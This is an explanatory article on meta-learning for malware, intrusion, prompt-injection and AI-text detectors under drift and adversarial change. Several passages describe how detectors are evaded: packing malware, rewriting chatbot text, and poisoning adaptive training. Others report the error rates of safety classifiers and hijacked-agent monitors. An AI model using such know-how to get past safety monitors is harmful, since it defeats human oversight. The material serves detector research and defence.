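# Meta-learning for detectors facing concept drift and adversarial attack

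## Deployed detectors and the ways their inputs change

Machine-learning detectors screen program files for malware, network traffic for break-ins, chatbot prompts for dangerous requests, and text, images and speech for signs that a machine produced them. Engineers train these detectors on past examples, but later inputs differ, partly because software, habits and language models change, and partly because attackers alter their inputs to avoid detection. Ordinary retraining needs many new labeled examples, which are usually unavailable just after a change. Meta-learning is one proposed remedy. It trains a detector on many small simulated changes so that it can adjust to the next one with only a few examples. Whether this can work depends a good deal on what has changed.

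### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector turns each input $x$ into a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Positives are the inputs that should be flagged (malware, attacks, harmful prompts, AI-written text), and negatives are all the others. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of positives that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, for example by blocking a harmless program or attributing a student's own essay to a chatbot. Lowering the threshold pushes both rates up, so a detector's error rates depend on the threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so a perfect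 ranking has an AUROC of 1 and random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

Malware detectors often rely on static analysis, which inspects a program file without running it. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) extracted nine families of static features from Windows programs and passed them to a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. Intrusion detectors commonly work on flows, which are records that summarise an exchange between two machines by features such as duration, packet sizes and ports. In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to sort flows into harmless traffic and ten kinds of attack.

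Anthropic has built a detector that screens conversations with its chatbot Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose a tolerable flag rate, 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and set one version's threshold to match it. A model that needed less computation screened all traffic first and sent about a tenth of it on for further screening. Its threshold could be loose because a flag at that stage only led to more computation. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

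Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, sorts passages into AI-written, AI-assisted and human-written. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tested it in *Hitting a Moving Target* and also trained their own detectors, which score single sentences and use a threshold of 0.5.

The phrase "AI detector" can mean an AI system that detects something or a system that detects the output of AI. All four examples fit the first meaning, but only the last fits the second, which is what a teacher usually means by the phrase. Both meanings matter for what follows because both kinds of detector use scores and thresholds in the same way.

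### Concept drift

Write $y$ for the correct label of an input. A deployed detector then faces a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, the frequency with which each input turns up together with each label. Concept drift is a change in that distribution over time, or, as Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, write it, $P_t(x,y) \neq P_{t+w}(x,y)$ for two moments separated by an interval $w$. It helps to split the distribution into two factors:

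$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

In covariate shift, also called virtual drift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, when a firm installs a new video-calling program, its network carries many unfamiliar flows that would have been just as harmless a year earlier. The detector may still misclassify them because it had few similar training examples, so its scores for them are close to guesses. In real drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes. A login from abroad at 3 a.m. may once have indicated an intruder, but after the firm hires staff in another time zone, the same record indicates an employee starting work.

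Label shift is easier to define with the other factorisation, $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$. The mix of classes, $P(y)$, changes, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a byte pattern might be ten times as common in malware as in clean files. If 1% of all files are malicious, a file with the pattern has about a 9% chance of being malicious. If a wave of attacks raises the share to 10%, that chance rises to about 53%. So label shift generally alters $P(y \mid x)$ too, and Khan and Sadaoui count a change in the class mix among the causes of real drift. It is a fairly benign cause, though, because a detector that ranked files correctly before the wave still does, and only its threshold is out of date.

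Drift also differs in pace. For a detector of AI text, the release of a new language model is an abrupt change. After GPT 5.4 came out on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues used it to rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram classed only 34% of the results as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was near-perfect on text from older models. A new version of Pangram in May performed much better. The size of the original drop is uncertain because Pangram's own test at the time gave a detection rate of 99.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their particular prompts and data may explain the difference.

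Network traffic mostly changes gradually. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) covers an enterprise network in which 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows, about 3%, had shifted from one month to the next. A system migration or a large change in the business can change traffic much faster. Recurring drift brings back an old distribution, as when holiday shopping changes the pattern of card payments every December. A model kept from the previous year may then fit again.

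### Changes that somebody makes on purpose

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. Aghakhani and colleagues made some by adding byte sequences common in harmless programs to malicious ones, without changing what the malicious programs did. Their classifier then missed malware it had previously detected.

In the terms above this is covariate shift, since the malware is still malware and only $x$ has changed. New software and new slang change the inputs without regard to the detector's decision boundary, so a fair amount of natural drift does no harm, whereas an attacker searches for changes that cause errors. Ren and colleagues describe this as a game in which the maker of a detector moves first. Once the detector is public, a user can keep editing a text until it passes, and can do the same to a retrained version. Accuracy on naturally drifted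 data is therefore a poor guide to accuracy under attack, and drift can itself change how often attacks succeed.

Poisoning means planting misleading data in what a model learns or adapts from. It corrupts the model itself and can affect any number of later decisions, whereas an adversarial example gets one input past an unchanged model. Gupta and colleagues' method picks out unusual flows for a human to label, then generates synthetic traffic to add to the training data. They acknowledge the danger of poisoning, since an attacker could craft traffic to mislead the selection. Unlike a frozen detector, any detector that keeps learning after deployment has some version of this problem.

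Wrong labels can damage a detector even when nobody has poisoned its training data. Researchers often take malware labels from VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that several of these products flag harmless programs because of how their developers compressed them. These errors end up in training sets, but nobody chose them to create a particular weakness.

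### Two cases that strain the definitions

Drift is harder to classify in practice. For credit card fraud, Khan and Sadaoui classify the changed habits of holiday shoppers as real drift and the new tactics of fraudsters as virtual drift, but one could argue for the reverse, since the classification depends largely on which features $x$ includes.

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. Malware authors use packers to hide their code from static analysis, while honest developers use them to shrink downloads and protect their code from copying. Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in about 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the benign software in a security vendor's collection of files from customers.

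Suppose legitimate developers start using a packer that mostly malware authors used before. If $x$ is the whole program, including what it does when it runs, this is covariate shift, because packing a program doesn't change whether it is malicious. A static detector uses a narrower $x$. Suppose its main clue is a trace of that packer, and 1,000 files carry the trace, 900 of them malicious. If legitimate developers then add 2,000 harmless files with the trace, the probability that a file with the trace is malicious falls from 90% to 30%, which is real drift for this detector.

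Detectors do rely on such clues. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on benign files from one group of packers and malicious files from another, it classified files by their packer and ignored whether they were malicious. They also packed 613 standard Windows 10 programs with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal, where at least five of the six engines based on static machine learning flagged 553 of them. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) found the same reliance in a newer type of neural network. Some 85–90% of the network's most important features were traces of packing, file metadata or text fragments, with little bearing on what the program does. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the paper's main experiments reused the 50,724 files from the earlier study.

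Retraining on packed benign files solves only part of the problem. In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, adding these files to the training data kept both false positives and false negatives fairly low, so packers evidently leave some usable information intact. But when they left a single packer out of training, the false-positive rate on files from that packer reached 44%, 47% and 83% for three of the packers they tried. When they encrypted every file completely with their own packer, the classifier could not separate malicious files from benign ones even after training on such files, since adaptation cannot help if the features carry no information about the label.

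Packed malware is an adversarial example if its author packed it to fool a detector, but not if the author packed it to make the file smaller, even though the bytes may be the same in both cases.

Human writers who pick up the habits of chatbots raise a different difficulty. Some evidence suggests that people do this even in speech, where they cannot paste in a chatbot's words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tracked "delve", a word early ChatGPT used often, in unscripted science and technology podcasts. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, its use was about 44% above a forecast based on the histories of other words. It later fell to 15% below the forecast, around the time the word became notorious. In an experiment, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of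 two synonyms, such as "mug" for "cup". When they described new pictures afterwards, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Other observational evidence is weaker. The speech data in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) showed a moderate and selective convergence on chatbot vocabulary but no significant rise in "delve", and could not establish what had caused the change.

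When people start to write like chatbots, a detector of AI text faces drift rather than an attack, because the writers are not trying to evade it. The drift begins as covariate shift, with human texts appearing in a style that was rare among the human texts in training. But the label $y$ records whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and either can produce the same sentence. As more people write in this style, the probability that such a sentence came from a chatbot falls, which is real drift. For a packed program, more detailed features could in principle resolve this kind of ambiguity, but a text detector already has the whole text. Someone who runs chatbot output through a rewriting tool to evade the detector Pangram produces an adversarial example, even if the result reads exactly like the prose of an honest writer.

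The correct label for a text can also change. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) notes that people edit chatbot text or mix it with their own, and a school or journal has to decide which of these texts still count as human writing. If it changes that rule, $P(y \mid x)$ changes even if the texts stay the same.

Human writing also drifts without the influence of chatbots. Ren and colleagues calibrated a widely used word-frequency method on text from 2010 and applied it to later abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The method estimated that 2.3% of sentences were machine-written in 2010 and 15.1% in 2020, when the true figure was close to zero.

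### Rare attacks and false alarms

Errors of that kind weigh heavily because most of what a detector screens is harmless. The measure to watch is precision, the share of flagged items that really are positives. It depends on the base rate $r$, the share of positives among all items, as well as on recall $R$ and the false-positive rate $F$. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, gives the relation:

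$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,r}{R\,r + F\,(1-r)}$$

Take a million items and a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Share malicious | Malicious items | Caught | Harmless items | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,500 | 990,000 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 999,000 | 9,990 | 9% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in both rows. Label shift alone has lowered the probability that a flagged item is malicious from about one in two to one in eleven. Better recall would hardly help, because even a detector that caught all 1,000 malicious items in the second row would have a precision of only 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring precision back to 49%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) draws the same conclusion,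 arguing that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection. How much precision is enough depends on the action a flag triggers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a callback before a large bank transfer, which can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision was 0.117 when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. So a covariate shift in the harmless inputs alone can cut precision by two thirds.

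### How far performance falls

Many studies of drift report a single number, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It also changes with the base rate because precision does. For example, the detector in the table has an F1 of about 0.65 in the first row and 0.16 in the second.

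Gupta and colleagues trained their intrusion detector on CIC-IDS 2017, a public set of labelled traffic from a test network, and its F1 was 0.99. On the 2018 edition, its F1 was only 0.61, although the types of attack were largely the same. F1 was still 0.90 for one flooding attack and for password guessing against SSH, a protocol for remote logins, but it was zero for botnet traffic and for password guessing against FTP, a protocol for file transfer.

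The 2017 network had 10 victim machines and the 2018 network had 420, and some attacks came in new variants. Training on 2018 and testing on 2017 gave a similarly poor 58%, which suggests that the gap mostly reflects differences between the two networks rather than one year of ageing. The F1 in this comparison equals the plain accuracy, so 0.61 is best read as the share of flows that the model classified correctly. Traffic that a Spanish internet provider recorded on its own network gives a fairer test of time alone. On that traffic, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.687 between July and August.

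Some of these losses are easy to repair. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained three versions of a detector on traffic from Monday to Thursday and ran them unchanged on 703,000 flows from Friday. The scores of attack flows fell below the threshold. During a stretch of port scans, in which an attacker probes machines for open services, the three versions flagged between 10% and 51% of the attacks. Their AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.98, which means they largely ranked attacks above benign flows, so a lower threshold could have recovered part of the loss without retraining. In other periods, one version lost this ranking as well.

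Changing the threshold does not always help. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts that touched on security, and it gave most of these false alarms a score of 0.9 or more. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while holding false positives on that set to 10%. Further training on 419 harmless prompts made for the purpose nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts made the same way, but on prompts from public collections the rate fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Training on examples that merely resemble the new inputs may therefore not be enough, and the detector may need labelled examples from the new distribution itself.

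Labeled examples of the new inputs are scarce because someone has to verify each label. This takes time and expertise for network traffic, and it has become difficult for human writing from after 2022 because any text on the internet may now come from a chatbot. The examples are also late, because an attack or text generator must be in use before anyone can collect and label what it produces. By then the detector has been running on the new inputs for some time, as Pangram had for about two months after the release of GPT 5.4.

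## How meta-learning trains a detector to adapt

Ordinary training makes poor use of the few verified examples available soon after a change. A large network can fit ten examples perfectly in many different ways, most of which work badly on new examples. Meta-learning narrows the options in advance. The designer repeatedly adapts the model to small sets of examples from past changes, tests the result on further examples, and adjusts the model so that it adapts better in the next round.

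### Tasks, support sets and query sets

Each round of meta-training, called an episode, uses a task, which is a small learning problem with its own data. Suppose a security firm has two years of labelled files and treats each month as a task. It picks a month and draws five malicious and five harmless files. The model adapts to these ten files, called the support set. The task is 5-shot because there are five files per class. The firm then tests the adapted model on other files from the same month, called the query set, and uses the errors to improve the model before picking another month.

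The query set must not overlap the support set, or a model that had only memorised its ten support files would look perfect. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) uses the test error on each task as the training error of the whole process. If the firm will adapt its detector on the first files of a new month to judge the later ones, the training tasks should also put early files in the support set and later files in the query set.

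Most of the basic research used images, where tasks are easy to make. Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and miniImageNet has 600 photographs for each of 100 classes. A typical task is to tell five randomly chosen classes apart. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained its 5-shot models on 40,000 such tasks. Finn and colleagues set aside 1,200 Omniglot characters for training, which allow about 20 trillion different sets of five. By contrast, the security firm can draw many different files from each of its 24 months, but it has only 24 examples of what a month's files can look like.

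### The inner and outer loops of MAML

Finn and colleagues introduced MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $S_i$ and $Q_i$ for the support and query sets of task $i$, and $L_S(\theta)$ for the loss, a measure of the model's error on a set $S$. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way reduces it. The inner loop takes such a step on the support set:

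$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. In practice the inner loop often takes several steps, and it starts from the same $\theta$ for every task. The outer loop looks for the starting weights that give the lowest query loss after adaptation:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i') = \min_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta)\big)$$

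Joint training on the same tasks would minimise the total loss at $\theta$, before any adaptation. MAML minimises the loss after adaptation, so its initial weights can perform badly as long as one gradient step makes them perform well.

To improve $\theta$, the outer loop needs the gradient of the query loss with respect to the starting weights. Those weights enter $\theta_i'$ twice, once directly and once through the inner gradient, so the chain rule gives

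$$\nabla_\theta L_{Q_i}(\theta_i') = \big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_{S_i}(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. First-order MAML drops that matrix. It computes the gradient at the adapted weights and applies it unchanged to the starting weights. In the experiments of Finn and colleagues this made the network computation about 33% faster and hardly affected accuracy. On 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with five classes, first-order MAML scored 63.15% and full MAML 63.11%, and with one shot the figures were 48.07% and 48.70%. A partial explanation they offer is that networks of this kind are almost linear over short distances, which makes most second derivatives close to zero.

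They also compared MAML with joint training on sine waves. Each task was one wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and a small network had to recover the curve from a few of its points. The jointly trained network failed because the same input has a different correct output in each wave, so its training examples conflicted, and it then overfitted the few points it received. The MAML network recovered the curve from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could infer the other half.

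Detectors often face a milder version of this problem. Under pure covariate shift, the tasks do not contradict one another, so joint training is a stronger alternative to meta-learning. Real drift makes the tasks conflict, as with the 3 a.m. login from abroad, and no single set of weights can classify that login correctly in both months unless other features distinguish the two cases.

At deployment, MAML needs labels for the support set and a few gradient steps, after which the detector runs as fast as before. Checking the adapted detector may take more work than adapting it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the adapted model needs the same regression tests as after any other training run, and a vendor that adapts separately to 500 customers has 500 sets of weights to store and test. The support set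 is also too small for choosing the detection threshold. Five harmless files can't show whether a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files or 0.1%, so the vendor still needs a large sample of recent harmless inputs.

### A worked example with two tasks

A model with a single weight $w$ is enough to show why joint training, MAML and first-order MAML start from different places. Suppose there are two equally common tasks, A and B, each with a loss of the form

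$$L(w) = \tfrac{c}{2}(w-a)^2$$

The best weight for a task is $a$, and $c$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Task A has $c=1$ and $a=0$, and task B has $c=4$ and $a=10$. The inner step size is 0.2, and the support and query losses are the same.

The gradient is $c(w-a)$, so one step multiplies the distance to the best weight by $1-0.2c$. That leaves 80% of the distance in task A and 20% in task B, so the detector learns B faster.

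Joint training minimises $\tfrac12 w^2 + 2(w-10)^2$, which gives $w=8$. The solution lies near B's optimum because an error of the same size produces a larger loss on B than on A. One step then takes the weight to 9.6 for task B, with a loss of 0.32, but only to 6.4 for task A, with a loss of 20.48. The total loss is 20.8, nearly all of it from task A, which adapts more slowly.

MAML minimises the loss that remains after the step:

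$$\tfrac12(0.8w)^2 + 2\big(0.2(w-10)\big)^2 = 0.32w^2 + 0.08(w-10)^2$$

The minimum is at $w=2$, where the total is 1.28 + 5.12 = 6.4. The starting point can be far from B because a single step covers most of the distance.

First-order MAML adds the gradients at the adapted weights, $0.8w$ for A and $4 \times 0.2(w-10) = 0.8(w-10)$ for B. They cancel at $w=5$, where the total loss after one step is 8 + 2 = 10. Moving the start by 1 moves the adapted weight by 0.8 in task A but by only 0.2 in task B. First-order MAML treats both as 1, so it gives too much weight to starting close to B.

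| Training | Weight given to A and B | Start | Total loss before the step | Total loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 and 4 | 8 | 40 | 20.8 |
| First-order MAML | 0.8 and 0.8 | 5 | 62.5 | 10 |
| MAML | 0.64 and 0.16 | 2 | 130 | 6.4 |

Each start is an average of the two optima, weighted by $c$ for joint training, $c(1-\alpha c)$ for first-order MAML and $c(1-\alpha c)^2$ for MAML. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, derived the joint and MAML weights for linear regression with large support sets. They also found that if all tasks are equally quick to learn, MAML and joint training start from the same place and MAML has no advantage. Its advantage is large when some tasks are much slower to learn than others and the slow tasks have similar solutions that lie far from those of the quick ones. The excess error of joint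 training is then about $1 + R^2/r_H$ times that of MAML, where $R$ is the distance between the centres of the two groups and $r_H$ is the spread of the slow group.

That result requires a support set that is large compared with the number of input dimensions, which is awkward for few-shot learning, where support sets are small. Collins and colleagues note that the effective number of dimensions in real data may be much smaller than the nominal one. The advantage also depends on taking few steps. After ten steps in the example above, the total loss is 0.37 from the joint start and 0.02 from the MAML start, so both are close to zero. With real support sets, extra steps may also cause the model to fit the peculiarities of a few files, a risk the example leaves out.

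### Prototypes

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a method that adapts without changing any weights. A network $f_\phi$ turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place similar inputs close together. The prototype of class $k$ is the average embedding of its support examples $S_k$:

$$\mathbf{c}_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_j,y_j)\in S_k} f_\phi(x_j)$$

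The model then assigns a new input $x$ to classes according to its distance $d$ from each prototype:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-d(f_\phi(x),\mathbf{c}_k)\big)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\big(-d(f_\phi(x),\mathbf{c}_{k'})\big)}$$

Snell and colleagues used the squared Euclidean distance. In each training episode, they computed prototypes from the support set and adjusted $\phi$ to raise the probability of the correct class for the query examples. Computing the prototypes replaces the inner loop.

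In an example with one-number embeddings, three malicious support files have embeddings 6, 7 and 8, and three harmless ones have 1, 2 and 3, so the prototypes are 7 and 2. A new file at 5 has squared distances of 4 and 9 from them, which gives it a 99.3% probability of being malicious. The firm's ordinary software then changes, and three newly verified harmless files have embeddings 4, 5 and 6. Their mean, 5, becomes the harmless prototype, and the probability for the same file drops to 1.8%. The dividing line, halfway between the prototypes, moves from 4.5 to 6.

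In more dimensions, the dividing line becomes a flat surface. With squared Euclidean distance, classifying by nearest prototype is equivalent to applying a linear classifier to the embedding, with weights $2\mathbf{c}_k$ and a constant term $-\mathbf{c}_k^\top\mathbf{c}_k$ for each class. Any nonlinearity has to come from $f_\phi$, which stays fixed after training. If new malware and new harmless files fall in the same region of the embedding, moving the prototypes won't separate them.

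Once deployed, the detector needs little computation because it embeds the support set once, keeps one average vector (a prototype) per class and compares each new input only with those prototypes. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that this takes less computation than matching networks, an earlier method that compares every input with every support example. But a single prototype may represent a detector's positive class poorly, because that class can be very mixed. For example, the average of a file-encrypting program and a password stealer may resemble neither. A designer could give each malware family its own prototype, but would then need support examples from every family.

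Snell and colleagues found that training episodes usually work best with the same number of shots as at test time but more classes. Training on 20 classes at a time gave better accuracy on five-class tests than training on five, perhaps because the harder problem requires finer distinctions. A detector with only two labels can't add classes this way unless its training data also records the malware family or the text generator.

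### Hypernetworks

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. The idea goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on "fast weights" in 1992, and Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, gave it its name and modern form. For each layer $j$ of a main network they learned a short vector $z^j$, from which the hypernetwork $g$ produced the layer's weights:

$$K^j = g(z^j)$$

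Gradient descent trains both parts together, because the main network's error passes back through the generated weights to $g$. In one test, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated a layer's 12,544 weights from a vector of four numbers. The resulting network classified handwritten digits with 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for ordinary training.

Ha and colleagues wanted compact networks, and recurrent networks whose weights could vary along a sequence. Few-shot adaptation needs a different input. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) writes the general form as $\theta_z = g_\phi(z)$, where $z$ is any information that should shape the weights. For a detector, $z_i$ can be a summary of the support set of task $i$, and training over tasks becomes

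$$\min_\phi \sum_i L_{Q_i}\big(g_\phi(z_i)\big)$$

The outer loop now improves $\phi$, the hypernetwork's weights, and the inner loop becomes one pass through $g_\phi$. The summary doesn't need to include labels. It could be a description of the customer's network or an average of the last hour's traffic, if that information predicts which weights work well.

At deployment a hypernetwork therefore adapts without gradient steps and sometimes without labels, but it can need many parameters. Suppose one layer has a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix and $z$ has 64 numbers. A linear hypernetwork needs 64 million parameters to generate the whole matrix. Ha and colleagues had this problem with recurrent networks, so they kept one ordinary matrix and generated only a scaling factor for each row. In the example, that takes 64,000 extra parameters, but the hypernetwork can only rescale existing rows. According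 to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), early hypernetworks mostly generated complete weights for small networks, and later work broadened the range of outputs. REACT, a method for detecting intrusions and malware, adds generated weights to a set of shared ones.

### What the choice of tasks assumes

Prototypes, hypernetworks and MAML all minimise an average over training tasks, so the choice of tasks reflects how the designer expects the data to change. If each task is a month of data, the designer expects the next change to resemble past differences between months. Tasks made from different services or customers prepare a detector for a network it hasn't seen, but do little to prepare it for changes within one network over time. If each task covers one text or image generator, the designer expects new generators, and if each covers one attack method, the designer expects new methods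 of evasion.

In the two-task example, a wrong forecast of future tasks can lead to a much higher loss. Starting from $w=2$ is best if A and B are equally common. If every future task were like B, the MAML start would leave a loss of 5.12 after one step, while the joint start would leave only 0.32. A designer who knew in advance that nine in ten tasks would be like B should have used that proportion in training, and MAML would then have started at about $w=6.9$.

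The mix of easy and hard training tasks also mattered in image experiments by Collins and colleagues. Easy tasks had two classes with ten examples each, and hard tasks had 20 classes with one example each. When 99% of the training tasks were hard, MAML reached 21.7% accuracy on new hard tasks, compared with 9.5% for joint training. When only 1% were hard, MAML's accuracy fell to 11.8%, not far above the 8.2% for joint training. A designer concerned about a rare but difficult change, such as a complete replacement of the firm's software, may have to include it in the training tasks far more often than it occurs.

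Combining categories produces more tasks, for example one for each month at each customer. These tasks are not fully independent, since all customers may have received the same software update in the same month. A fair test therefore holds out whole months, customers or generators, and for drift over time it holds out the latest ones. If the designer splits the files at random, every test task closely resembles tasks in training, and the detector appears to adapt better than it will in use. Even a fair test covers only the kinds of change the designer listed, and adaptation can fail badly on other kinds.

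### Related approaches

Several other methods also address changing data. They differ mainly in the data they need and in when they need it.

| Approach | Data before the change | Data after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A labelled training set | Labelled examples, preferably many |
| Meta-learning | Labelled data divided into many tasks | A small support set, usually labelled |
| Continual learning | An initial labelled training set | A continuing stream of data, usually labelled |
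| Domain generalisation | Labelled data from several domains | None |
| Test-time adaptation | A labelled training set | The unlabelled inputs that the detector receives |

Once in use, a MAML detector adapts by ordinary fine-tuning, and it differs from other fine-tuned detectors only in how it was trained beforehand. Continual learning also aims to preserve what the model learned from old data while it learns from new data. This matters when drift recurs, as with holiday shopping, whereas a MAML detector can return to its starting weights.

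Domain generalisation tries to make adaptation unnecessary. It trains the model without any data from the target domain, whereas domain adaptation uses such data (*Machine learning with limited data*, 2021). Test-time adaptation adjusts the model using the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, for example by updating the averages with which a network rescales its inputs. It can begin within minutes, but without labels it can't detect that the correct label for a familiar input has changed, and attackers can poison the inputs it adapts to.

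When a new text generator comes out, a detector of AI text can at first rely only on domain generalisation. Test-time adaptation can start once enough of the new text arrives. A meta-trained detector can adapt once someone has verified a few examples, and conventional fine-tuning becomes possible some time after that. A designer can combine these methods, for instance by meta-training a detector to adapt on unlabelled support sets.

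### Fast learning or reusable features

Researchers disagree about why MAML works. Its starting weights may adapt unusually quickly to new tasks, or they may already compute features that suit most tasks and so need little change. Which explanation is right matters a lot in practice, because ordinary training can also produce good features.

In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested this by freezing layers. They trained a small image network with MAML and then let only its last layer, the head, adapt to new tasks. Accuracy on miniImageNet fell only from 63.1% to 61.0% with five shots and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one. Even when all layers were free to adapt, the representations in the earlier layers barely changed. The team then removed the inner loop from those layers during training as well. The resulting method, ANIL (almost no inner loop), scored 61.5% with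 five shots, ran each training step 1.7 times faster and adapted 4.1 times faster. Discarding the head at test time and classifying by similarity to the support examples, much as prototype methods do, gave 62.2% accuracy.

The head had to adapt partly because of the experiments' artificial setup, in which output number three might stand for "frog" in one task and "boat" in the next. A detector's output always means the same thing, so its head doesn't need to adapt for that reason. Most of the accuracy in these tests came from features that did not change. If the same holds for a detector, adjusting only its last layer or its threshold may work nearly as well as adapting the whole detector.

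Raghu and colleagues found that meta-training produced better reusable features than ordinary classification training. With the same similarity-based classifier on top, ANIL's features gave 62.2% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for features from ordinary training.

Chen and colleagues judged meta-learning less favourably. Their baseline trained a network on all the training classes in the usual way, froze it and fitted a new classifier to the support set. Earlier work had reported 51.04% accuracy for such a baseline on 5-shot miniImageNet. With standard data augmentation (cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images), it reached 62.53%, almost the same as MAML's 62.71%. The augmentation and the new classifier probably explain much of why ordinary features look better here than in the comparison by Raghu and colleagues.

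In a test more relevant to drift, Chen and colleagues trained the models on general objects from miniImageNet and tested them on bird species. The plain baseline scored 65.57%, prototypes 62.02% and MAML 51.34%. MAML improved substantially when it was given 100 adaptation steps instead of a few, so its starting point was of some use, but the few steps it was trained to take were not enough for so large a shift.

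Later work suggests that large shifts call for changes throughout the network. In *Revisiting Fine-tuning for Few-shot Learning* (2019), fine-tuning every layer reduced the accuracy lost by moving to a new domain from 15.9 to 6.9 percentage points. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) found that this helps when the support set is fairly large, but not on benchmarks such as miniImageNet, where shifts are small and there are only 5 or 25 support images. Meta-learning can also train a network to change its features. *BOIL* (2020) reverses ANIL by freezing the head and adapting every layer below it, and according to *Meta-ticket* (2022), it outperforms both MAML and ANIL across domains. MAML may therefore have solved the standard benchmarks by reusing features, but this may not be the best way to handle a large shift.

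Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared the two with the same architecture and optimiser, training every model until it stopped improving. Ordinary pretraining was better on average when the data had little diversity, and MAML was better when diversity was high.

Two studies from 2026 find a clear benefit from the inner loop itself. In *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks*, Tenenbaum and McCoy (2026) trained small networks to produce number sequences that follow a rule, such as repeating "5 42". Starting from MAML, transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, learned a new rule almost perfectly in one step, scoring 1.00 out of 1. Networks pretrained on the same data scored below 0.1 after brief adaptation. They also reached 1.0 with much longer training,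 so MAML's benefit was faster learning.

They also found that the weights of the adapted networks had a simple structure. Adding the weights of a network adapted to repeat "1 5" to those of one for "2 6", then subtracting those of one for "2 5", produces a network that repeats "1 6" without having been trained to. Pretrained networks showed this pattern less reliably. Tenenbaum and McCoy suspect that this structure helps with rapid learning but have not shown that it causes it. Their rules also resemble the sine waves more than most drift, because the correct continuation under one rule is wrong under another.

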